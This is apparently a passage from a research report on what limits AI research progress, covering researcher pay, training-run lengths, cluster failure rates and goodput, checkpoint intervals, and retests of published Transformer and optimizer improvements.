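Staff numbers at these companies are growing quickly, though more slowly than their computing. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, estimated that in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had about 7,400 employees, Google DeepMind 6,700 and Anthropic 2,300. These numbers were growing by factors of 2, 1.4 and 2.4 a year, respectively. Many of the estimates come from market research firms that don't publish their methods, and for OpenAI they are about twice as high as the counts in news reports. Heninger could not explain the discrepancy.

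Anthropic's listing figures suggest that it had roughly 5,300 employees, which is close to what Heninger's trend predicts. Fried reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee, and revenue over the previous twelve months was about $35 billion. At the third quarter's rate, the company was spending about $7.5 million a year on computing for every employee, including those who do no research.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year. An equivalent researcher at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, earns $100,000 to $200,000. Epoch AI puts the American salaries at about twice the Chinese ones even after adjusting for the cost of living.

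Headcount estimates for OpenAI differ, but it probably had between 5,000 and 15,000 employees in the third quarter of 2026. At $2.6 billion a quarter, its share-based pay would average between $700,000 and $2 million per employee a year, on top of salary. Individual amounts vary widely, since a few senior people may hold much of the stock, and the accounting cost of a share award can differ from what the employee eventually receives.

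The sums that companies offer to well-known researchers are much less certain. In June 2025 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who left OpenAI for Meta that month, publicly denied having received one. Altman had an interest in how a competitor's offers looked, and Beyer could speak only about a few people. Meta certainly ran a hiring campaign, but Altman's statement is not evidence of what anyone earned. Competition for researchers has continued into 2026. Epoch AI describes leading companies as paying "exorbitant amounts" for the best people and often poaching them from one another, and Anthropic lists hiring and retaining staff among the possible uses of the money it raises.

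### What one researcher can be worth

At a company with a large computing budget, a researcher can be worth very high pay without having superhuman talent. Suppose a company has a fixed research budget of $6 billion a year, which pays for 200 substantial tests at an average of $30 million each. If 10% of the tests produce a method worth keeping, the company gets 20 useful methods. If it then hires someone whose advice on what to test raises the success rate to 11%, the same budget yields 22. At the old success rate, the two extra methods would have required 20 more tests, costing $600 million.

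The general rule is

value = research budget × share of the budget the person influences × proportional gain in yield

By this estimate, a researcher who improves only one team's choices, covering 5% of the budget, is worth $30 million a year, while one who improves all the choices at a company with MiniMax's budget is worth about $14 million. The two are equally skilled, but the first directs more computing. The 10% gain is modest compared with what Kokotajlo and Lifland's eight respondents imagined from better choice of experiments, although they were imagining a whole company of top researchers.

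The example assumes that every useful method is equally valuable and that the company could have bought the extra tests. If no more chips are available, the company cannot make up for worse choices by buying more tests, and the researcher may be worth more than $600 million. If the two additional methods overlap with the other 20, the researcher is worth less.

A company would also struggle to tell whether it had hired well. With 200 tests and a 10% success rate, luck alone typically moves the year's number of successes up or down by about four, twice the gain in the example. The company has to judge candidates on reputation and past work, and a few famous results may attract very high bids whether or not the researcher would choose tests well again. The company doesn't need to pay a researcher's full value, only enough to outbid the next company, so salaries climb when several companies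 with large budgets want the same person.

### Know-how that moves with people

A new employee may also bring knowledge that the company would otherwise have to run experiments to get. Papers mostly describe what worked, but someone who spent two years on a rival's training team also remembers what the team tried and dropped, and at what size a promising method stopped helping. If a newcomer to the hypothetical company could rule out ten of its 200 planned tests, that would free $300 million for other tests.

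It is hard to say how much the spread of this knowledge depends on people moving. Epoch AI describes three ways it can spread: researchers gossip, they change jobs, and outsiders reconstruct methods from public information. In an example of the third, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible is often enough to make others put serious effort into it. Hiring an insider may therefore save months, but it may not be the only way to learn the method.

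Experience with very large runs is harder to get from outside. GPT-4.5's final run took an estimated three to five and a half months, so even a company that ran such jobs back to back would complete at most four a year. A newcomer has few chances to see how such runs go wrong, and only at a handful of companies.

Fast hiring makes experienced staff even scarcer. If a company multiplies its workforce by 2.4 in a year, as Heninger estimated for Anthropic, at least 58% of its employees have been there for less than a year. At OpenAI's rate, at least half have. Many of the newcomers have worked elsewhere in AI, but they still have to learn the company's software and what its earlier experiments found. Teaching them takes experienced staff away from running experiments.

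Some researchers leave for companies with less computing, as when staff went from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI, while many academics move to employers with more. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and guesses that higher pay is part of the reason. On balance, these moves probably favour the companies with the most chips, which can offer higher salaries and larger experiments.

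### What high pay can show

High pay is good evidence that companies expect a lot from particular people, but it doesn't show that talent is the bottleneck and compute is not. The hypothetical company had a fixed budget and its machines were fully used. It would pay a fortune for one researcher because computing was scarce and that person would waste less of it.

Pay would also be high if good researchers were rare and a team needed one to have anything worth testing. If researchers are valuable because they direct computing, the highest pay should go to the people who decide how a company uses its largest clusters, and pay should rise with the computing budget. If skilled people are scarce everywhere, companies with few chips should also be offering high pay, including to engineers who never work on large runs.

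The salaries at DeepSeek fit the first explanation, since DeepSeek has far less computing power than OpenAI. They also fit the simpler explanation that DeepSeek hires in a different labour market and has less money to spend. Economists have tried to separate such effects by comparing wages with the price of chips over time. This can't be done from the company accounts, because none of these companies reports researchers' pay separately from that of other staff.

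## Machine records: long training runs and interrupted jobs

Operators of large clusters log when each job starts, stops and resumes, so their records are a better guide than spending figures to how much useful work the chips did. These records and the lengths of known training runs show how much time research loses to waiting and to broken machines.

### How long large runs last

OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). GPT-4.5 probably took longer. Runs at smaller developers can be shorter. Reflection, for example, trained its first open model for 22 days on 6,144 chips, followed by about four weeks of reinforcement learning on some 10,500 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

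Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for notable AI models of all kinds has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. In a sample of 38 of the largest language models, it estimated faster growth, by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

Companies could have used better hardware to finish training runs sooner, but for their largest models they have mostly preferred to train something bigger. Lee calculates that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could complete around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the time OpenAI needed for one.

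### Why a run has a best length

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, asked when a company should start a run that has to finish on a fixed date. An early start gives the run more time, but a later one lets the company buy better chips and use better methods. Suppose the run starts at time S and ends at time T, and the computing power available at the start grows at rate g a year. By the deadline, the run has done

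total = P × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where P is the computing power available at time zero. The derivative with respect to S is

P × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1]

which is zero when T − S = 1/g. If the planned run is longer than this, the company gains by waiting, because each month of delay adds more speed than it costs in running time. If the planned run is shorter, the company should start sooner.

The rate g is continuous, so it equals the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that better hardware alone gave a g of 0.281, or about 32% more computing per dollar each year. The best run length is then 3.6 years. Epoch AI later estimated that methods improve threefold a year and hardware by a factor of 1.35. Together, these give a g of ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 for effective compute, and the best length falls to 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If runs keep getting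 longer at the recent rate, they will reach that limit around May 2027, although Epoch AI's 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029.

A run half as long as the best length that ends on the same date still gets 82% of the maximum, and one twice as long gets 74%. A company therefore loses little by choosing a somewhat shorter run, and it has reasons to do so that the formula doesn't include. Long runs have more breakdowns, and nobody knows exactly how fast chips and methods will improve. A company that rents its chips can also wait and use a larger number of them for a short time.

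Being able to add chips during a run has the opposite effect, because a company no longer has to wait for its budget to grow before starting, though it may still be stuck with the methods it began with. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026, and with their 2022 growth rates the best run length was 10.2 months.

The formula's most important omission is the delay in learning from the result. It finds the largest run that a company can complete by a given date, without accounting for other work that depends on how the model turns out. A company that trained continuously in 8.6-month runs would see about 1.4 full-size results a year. With three-month runs, it would see four and could correct the mistakes of each in the next. This may be why known runs are still well short of the limit. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, an online post, tested the formula on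 past runs and found that they fit within all but the shortest of its limits. However, it found little support for the idea that researchers choose run lengths by the formula's reasoning.

### How one fault stops thousands of chips

Because the chips in a large run exchange results at every training step, they all have to wait if one stops responding. The software that handles the exchange usually needs a complete list of chips at the start, so it can't continue without the broken one. The whole job stops, a spare machine takes over, and every chip reconnects, loads the last saved copy of the model and repeats the training done since that save.

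A crash with a clear error message takes about a minute to detect. A chip that hangs produces no message, and the job may sit idle until a timer expires 30 or 60 minutes later.

Larger jobs stop more often because they contain more parts that can fail. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, gives the example of network links that last five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so a cluster with 100,000 such links will lose one roughly every 26 minutes. More generally,

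time between interruptions = 1 ÷ (number of servers × failures per server per day)

In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) measured 6.5 failures per thousand servers per day on the larger of two research clusters at Meta. A job on 16,384 chips fills 2,048 of these servers, so it should fail about 13 times a day, or every 1.8 hours. A job on 131,072 chips would fail every 14 minutes. Jobs on eight chips went 47.7 days between failures.

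The formula wrongly assumes that every server is equally likely to fail. Jobs on 1,024 chips failed every 7.9 hours, while the formula gives 29 hours. Kokolis and colleagues also found 24 unusually bad servers, 1.2% of the larger cluster, that were involved in 13% of its daily jobs. After Meta began finding and removing such servers, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more chips fell from 14% to 4%.

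New generations of hardware can be less reliable than old ones. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory. *SIGMA* (2025), which deals with training on newly introduced chips, reports that these chips also fail in new ways that existing alerts often miss.

### What interruptions have cost since Llama 3

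Meta's training of Llama 3 is the best-known example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions over 54 days of a run on up to 16,384 chips. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, an average of one unexpected stop every 3.1 hours. Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automation handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The run still had a goodput above 90%, meaning that over 90% of machine time advanced the training after subtracting crashes, restarts and idle time.

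ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, has done better. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes the whole group of machines under suspicion, without trying to identify the exact chip at fault, and brings in spares that have already passed their checks. A three-month job on 9,600 chips reached a goodput of up to 97% with this system.

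Wan and colleagues also counted about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 jobs in three months. In 17% of the incidents, engineers had stopped a working job to change its code or data. Such changes can make up for the time lost in stopping. By improving the code as training went on, ByteDance's engineers raised the chips' utilisation by 25% over the three-month job and by 58% over another that lasted a month.

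In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) report a goodput of 95% to 97% for a recurring job on about 32,000 chips. Faulty memory on the chips was the most common cause of interruption. With 100,000 chips, they find that a failure would occur every 18 minutes, almost three times as often as the smaller job's failure rate would predict. Recovery would take up to ten minutes, partly because reconnecting the chips would take about 200 seconds, against 17 seconds with 16,000 chips. That would leave only eight minutes in every 18 for training, a goodput of 44%.

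Their remedy is to divide the chips into groups of several thousand, each training a complete copy of the model on different data. When a chip fails, only its group restarts. The others continue, and the restarted group catches up later. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises goodput to 80%. In tests on 256 chips, the method did not significantly harm the finished model.

Reflection had more trouble training Beam. Goodput was 77% over the 21.9 days, or about 83% excluding the 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else. Training was interrupted 103 times and resumed after a median of 9.7 minutes. At that rate, the interruptions would total only about 17 hours, so most of the 80 hours lost presumably went to repeated work and a few long stoppages. The company relaunched the job with its accumulated fixes for the last fifth of the training steps, and goodput rose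 to 92%.

Goodput also leaves out some of the time lost to restarts. After a restart, Beam's chips took a median of 50 minutes to return to 95% of their normal speed, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before they reached it. Including recovery, a restart typically lost the job about an hour.

In the table, the interruption rates follow from the reported counts, run lengths and numbers of chips.

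| Job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Interruptions per 1,000 chips per day | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 0.47 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | 12 hours | 0.20 | up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 0.29 | 95–97% |
| Reflection, Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 0.83 | 77% |
| Meta, largest scale | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 0.80 | 44%, or 80% with partial restarts |

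ByteDance's rate is low even though it includes deliberate stops. Beam used the fewest chips and had the highest rate of interruptions per chip, so the number of chips explains only part of the difference. Reflection found that the frequency of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on its own training software. However, the companies chose to publish these records, and other companies with worse results may not have published theirs.

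### How often to save progress

A failed job resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Beam's checkpoints for the 22-day run took up 7.7 terabytes each. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a failure.

Suppose a save takes time w, failures come every M on average, and the job saves at intervals of t. Saving then takes up a fraction w/t of the time. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average, so repeated work takes up another t/2M. The sum is smallest when

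t = √(2 × w × M)

With a one-minute save and three hours between failures, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take up about 5.3% of the time, 10.5% in all. If a save pauses training for only one second, the best interval drops to about two and a half minutes and the total to 1.4%. The formula assumes that failures are random and much further apart than saves.

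Engineers have therefore put a lot of work into saving the state of training in the background. ByteDance's system copies it while the chips keep computing, and can save after every step with an overhead of less than 0.9%.

Restarts then become the main expense. A ten-minute restart every three hours costs 5.6% of the time, however often the job saves.

### Job logs from research clusters

Companies use only a minority of their computing time for final training runs, so logs from clusters shared by many researchers better reflect everyday research. Kokolis and colleagues analysed 11 months of records from Meta's two clusters, covering four million jobs. On the larger cluster, 60% of jobs completed, 24% ended with a program error and 10% were stopped to make room for higher-priority jobs. Hardware faults hit only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of machine time. Much less than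 18.7% was lost, because a job that has saved its progress repeats only the work since the last save.

Failures are common in other clusters too, and broken chips cause few of them. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers 1.4 million jobs over two and a half years on an academic system. About a quarter of the jobs did not succeed, but only 4,322 of those, roughly 1%, failed right after a chip error. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019), a study of a Microsoft cluster, lists unreadable input files and failed checkpoints among the causes of failure. Jobs on more than four chips failed more often there than smaller ones.

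Most failed jobs use little computing time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that about 40% of jobs in a cluster used to develop language models failed, but that these jobs used only 10% of the computing time because they mostly failed early. A program that crashes in its first minute because of a typing mistake counts as a failed job but uses almost no computing time.

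Jobs that people cancelled made up about 7% of the jobs in that cluster but used over 60% of the computing, while jobs that ran to completion used only 20% to 30%. The computing used by cancelled jobs was not all wasted. Researchers cancelled large runs because the model was already good enough, because the settings looked poor, or to make an adjustment after a sudden rise in loss. Some of the cancelled jobs, though, had stalled without an error message and occupied their chips until somebody noticed.

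Small experiments can lose a lot of time even when nothing fails. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a 151.5-minute job on 128 chips that spent only 90 minutes training. Most of the remaining time went to compiling the program and preparing the machines. An hour of preparation matters little in a three-month run, but a researcher who launches several short tests a day loses that time with each test.

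Small jobs are also delayed more by queues. On Meta's clusters, the largest jobs tended to have the highest priority and could displace others that had run for at least two hours. Top-priority runs on 2,048 to 4,096 chips spent an estimated 90% of their time on productive work, even counting time in the queue. When a large job fails and restarts, it can displace smaller ones again. One job on 1,024 chips restarted 35 times and displaced other jobs 548 times. Displaced jobs accounted for 16% of the productive time that the larger cluster lost to hardware failures.

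*Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) found that about three quarters of GPU jobs in the clusters it examined lasted under 17 minutes. Most of these were for debugging or evaluating models, and many short debugging jobs faced severe delays in the queue. If a 15-minute test waits an hour for a machine, the researcher gets an answer after 75 minutes, and faster chips would hardly help.

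Publicly funded projects can face queues even during their main training runs. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training language models for 36 and 49 days on a new shared cluster and gives an expected time of about 215 days for a larger model. Once the cluster opened to other users, each new job, including any that replaced an interrupted one, had to wait until enough machines were free.

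### Crashes and failed ideas

A run that needs 90 days of productive time takes 93 days at a goodput of 97%, 108 days at Reflection's 83% and 205 days at 44%. Machine failure therefore adds days, or at worst a week or two, to a long run at a company with well-prepared systems and up to about 32,000 chips. At 100,000 chips, it could more than double the run's length unless the company can restart only the part that failed.

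After a crash, the team resumes from a checkpoint and eventually gets the result it would have had without the crash. An experiment that finishes and disproves its idea has already produced a result, and its goodput, the share of computing time that advances the run, may have been close to 100%.

The hypothetical company from the previous section ran 200 tests a year, and 10% of them produced a useful method. If faults had been wasting a tenth of its machine time, eliminating them would let the company run 222 tests and find about 22 useful methods instead of 20. That is about the same gain as from hiring the researcher who raised the success rate to 11%. But nine in ten tests would still fail because the ideas being tested don't work.

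Engineers can't always tell which kind of failure has occurred. ByteDance's engineers traced 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses in their largest jobs to their own code and 21 to the infrastructure. Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong results, which can make the loss jump or turn the model's numbers into nonsense, as a bad training method might. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

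## Controlled comparisons: how often new methods fail

In the last two sections, we assumed that 10% of a hypothetical company's tests produced a useful method. No leading AI company has published a count of all the ideas it has tried, but outsiders can at least measure how often published improvements still help when somebody else tests them under equal conditions.

### Google's retest of the Transformer

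By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, yet widely used models stayed close to the original 2017 design. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt many of these changes in one codebase at Google for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Their standard model had 223 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Nearly every variant matched it in either parameter count or number of arithmetic operations, and the team kept the training settings fixed. They trained each variant in full once, ran the first eighth of training five times to measure random variation, and then tested the variants on language tasks and translation.

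In the main results of *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 15 of the 51 variants finished with a lower loss than the standard model. That count overstates the successes, because five of the 15 are versions of one idea, and several others lowered the loss by 0.01 or less or made the model much slower. Zhao, Lu and colleagues put the number of meaningful improvements at about five.

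Errors in the rebuilt code could have caused some of the failures, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to check it. Six replied, and all six approved. The fixed settings might also have put new methods at a disadvantage, so the team tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and the best reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the standard model's 2.182. Narang and colleagues concluded that many improvements probably depend on details of the software in which their inventors tested them. Several of the changes that helped came from the codebase Narang's team was using.

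In the retest, an activation function called SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalisation beat the standard model, and both are now part of the usual design of open models such as Llama. Mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each word, also did well and is now common in large models.

### Optimizers after equal tuning

An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of text. AdamW has long been the usual choice, and papers on rival optimizers often claim that these train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately, then calculated how much more data AdamW would have needed to match each rival's final loss.

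No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the best ones reached that speed only on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters they were 1.1 times as fast and no longer improved the model's answers. AdamW averaged 67.2% on a set of standard tests, against 67.0% for Muon, one of the strongest rivals. Extending the trend to 7 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

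Many of the original claims came from comparing a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers took their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 0.1 billion parameters. A rival no better than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore have looked twice as fast. The paper on Soap, another rival, tuned AdamW independently, and its claim of a 1.4-fold speedup was the closest to the retest result.

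It is less certain that the advantage disappears in large models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports steady gains for the same family of optimizers when researchers adjust the settings properly for each model size. Wen and colleagues themselves found that the advantage grew when they trained a model of a given size on more data. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, trained it with a variant of Muon, so at least one company judged the gain worthwhile.

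### Newer changes, retested in 2026

Zhao and colleagues, at Tencent, repeated the Google exercise with 19 newer changes to the Transformer (they count 20 by including the unmodified baseline). They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each change on the same 23 billion word pieces and scored it on 12 tests of language and knowledge. Six scored better than the baseline by more than twice the usual variation between runs, six scored worse by more than that, and seven showed no clear difference.

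Some of the six apparent gains could be luck. If none of the 19 changes did anything and each had a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one false result would be

1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 62%

Only two gains remained after a correction for the number of tests. One of these, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The only clear success left was Softpick, a change to attention.

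That count is probably too harsh. Seven of the promising versions finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. The baseline was a single run, and if it came out low by chance, all seven would look better than they are. But even the smallest gain is more than four times the standard deviation at the smaller size. A strict correction avoids false successes but also discards some real ones. The order of the seven also changed so much between the two sizes that the smaller test was a poor guide to which would help most.

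Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each change, and they had to leave out part of one method's original design. Some of the methods that failed might therefore work with more care. But comparing loss alone misses some failures. One version had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline but scored 16 points lower on the language tests.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

If a method's benefit changes with scale, testing it at one size gives little evidence of how well it will work at other sizes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from published results that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It attributed very little of this gain to methods whose benefit grows with scale.

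Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for that gain by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one improvement at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. The improvements included activation functions, normalisation, optimizers and ways of representing word order. Most cut the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. All the improvements together, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlapped a good deal.

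The team then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. They looked at reducible loss, which leaves out the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. For a run of C FLOP, it fell in proportion to C^−0.093 with the Transformer and C^−0.067 with the LSTM. The Transformer's compute multiplier over the LSTM therefore grows in proportion to

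C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

so a run with 100 times the computing has a multiplier about six times as large. Within the experiments it rose from 7.9 to 29, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to 77 at the scale of training runs in 2017.

They identified one other gain that depends strongly on scale, a better rule for dividing computing between model size and training data. Researchers at OpenAI published a rule in 2020 that favoured larger models, and a team at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. The two rules perform about equally well at the sizes the OpenAI team tested, but the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Later work attributed the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments.

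At the scale of 2023, the estimated total gain is a factor of 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where successive multipliers add up. But this total is an extrapolation to runs tens of thousands of times larger than those in the experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves agreed with the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most software progress.

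A team with only small machines could drop such a method before reaching the sizes where it helps. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on computing would make the most valuable methods harder to discover as well as to use.

This dependence may be weaker than history suggests, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods favoured large runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed such methods because their computing budgets kept growing. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for different ones.

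### Whether small tests can predict large gains

In its notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought suggests that the dependence on scale may be even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture of experts a fixed multiplier of 2, but two later estimates, which both grow with scale, are 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, Forethought also calculated that methods would have doubled in efficiency about every 13 months for someone who never trained with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with every seven months for those whose runs kept growing.

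Forethought adds that larger experiments make a good method easier to recognise. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat a carefully tuned LSTM, while at a small scale poor tuning could hide the difference. More computing can therefore make up for some lack of research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue. Forethought thinks the finding could either lower or raise estimates of future progress with fixed computing. It could lower them because past progress at a fixed scale was slower than people believed, or raise them because today's much larger machines may have opened up methods that nobody has explored.

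Others reply that small tests are enough to predict what will work at full size. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments that used a thousandth of the computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from history that near-frontier experiments aren't essential. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress in methods has not slowed.

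Henry Josephson, who wrote the post, answers that a "small" test is now larger than it used to be. A test on a few hundred modern chips is small beside a frontier training run, but it uses far more computing power than researchers had a few years ago. Companies may have kept up their progress because these tests grew too.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give both sides some support. The team needed only eight chips and three days to see that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so a small laboratory could have discovered this. But they could not estimate to within a factor of ten how large the advantage would become. Most improvements also change the slope much less than the Transformer did. Removing four post-2017 changes together moved the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, though that difference would still raise their combined multiplier by about 70%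 over five orders of magnitude. Small tests can probably find the rare large advance, but they are much less reliable for the more common modest gains.

### Why one run is not enough

Two runs with the same method don't give exactly the same loss, because each starts from random parameters and usually reads the training data in a random order. A number called the seed sets both. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that had compared methods assuming a second run would repeat the first. When they changed only the seed, the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. Some of the differences they had reported were too small to distinguish from the effect of the seed.

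In the Google study, the standard model's loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 across its five short runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on little data. Training also occasionally goes badly wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) trained five small models with nine new seeds each and found mostly consistent results, with a few outlying runs.

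Suppose a team wants to know whether a change is a real improvement. For a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm and a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gain, it needs roughly

runs per method = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ true gain)²

The exponent of 0.093 converts a compute multiplier into a reduction in loss. For example, a multiplier of 1.1 lowers reducible loss by 0.9%, because 1.1^−0.093 is 0.991. The table assumes a reducible loss of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.005.

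| True compute multiplier | Fall in loss | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.0045 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 0.0088 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 0.017 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 1 |

With only one run of each method, a change worth a factor of 1.1 would look worse than the old method about one time in ten, and a change worth 1.05 would look worse one time in four. If the standard deviation were 0.008, the team would need more than two and a half times as many runs. It would also need slightly more runs if it had to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs.

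These repeats use machines that could otherwise run larger tests. On a scaling ladder where each step takes ten times as much computing time, ten repeats at one size use as much as a single run at the next. Repeating a small test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't show whether the method works at a larger size.

Researchers seldom repeat large training runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes the variation between repeated runs as too expensive to measure for large models, and proposes using the variation between the last few checkpoints of one run as a substitute. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), independent repeats are uncommon even for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its own experiments mostly used three seeds per version and found no clear benefit from a proposed change to the optimizer. The repeats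 made this result more useful than a single disappointing run, because they showed that any missed gain was at most 0.005 in loss at one training budget and 0.0003 at a larger one.

### How tuning and selection create false successes

Suppose a team tests 20 changes that have no effect, running each once. If it knows the baseline's loss accurately, the best of the 20 will appear to lower loss by an average of 1.87 standard deviations, or about 0.009. That is as large as the gain from a true multiplier of 1.1. If the team publishes only this result, readers can't tell it from a real improvement, and another group that repeats the test will probably find no gain.

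The same thing can happen while tuning. If researchers try 25 settings for their own method and one for the old method, their method benefits both from better settings and from 25 chances of a lucky run. Giving both methods the same amount of tuning removes most of this bias, but a lucky run can still lead researchers to choose the wrong setting. Wen and colleagues accepted a new setting if it lowered loss by more than 0.003. That threshold is less than the standard deviation in the Google study, although their own runs may have varied less.

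Using the same settings for both methods can also be unfair, because researchers have usually spent years refining the old method's settings. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion worked best with about six times as much weight decay as AdamW. Weight decay keeps a model's parameters from growing too large. A retest that uses the same settings for both methods can therefore reject a new method that would work with better settings. Gundlach and colleagues cite an older optimizer that researchers long considered much worse for training Transformers than Adam, AdamW's predecessor. A later study found that the gap nearly disappeared with the right settings.

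False successes make up a larger share of apparent improvements when good ideas are rare. Suppose a company tests 200 ideas, of which 20 work, and repeats each test enough times to detect four fifths of the good ones. It will find 16 good ideas, but about one in 40 of the other 180 will also look like an improvement by luck, adding four or five false successes. If only four of the 200 ideas work, the company will find about three good ones and five false ones with the same tests. More than half of the apparent improvements would then fail in a later test, even if the researchers tuned everything fairly.

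### From published methods to raw ideas

Between a tenth and a third of the changes in the two Transformer studies helped, depending on how strictly one counts. These figures don't measure the success rate of ideas inside a laboratory, because published methods have already passed their inventors' tests and researchers rarely write papers about the ideas they dropped. If researchers publish one idea in five, and a quarter of those pass a fair retest, then 5% of the original ideas have proved useful, though some of the rejected ideas may also have been good.

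Companies may do better or worse than this. Their staff can use unpublished results to avoid ideas others have already tried. Companies may also keep their best methods secret, which would make published methods look worse by comparison. But a company that has already adopted the easy improvements has a stronger baseline to beat, so a larger share of its new ideas may fail.

Direct counts of failures are very rare. Narang and colleagues' two successes in 25 attempts come closest, but all 25 were attempts to tune one method rather than tests of separate ideas. Amodei has remarked that companies regularly find compute multipliers, but he doesn't say how many attempts they make, so we can't calculate a success rate. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss the case for AI companies to publish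 the internal data that could settle such questions.

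## How research leaders judge feasibility and choose projects

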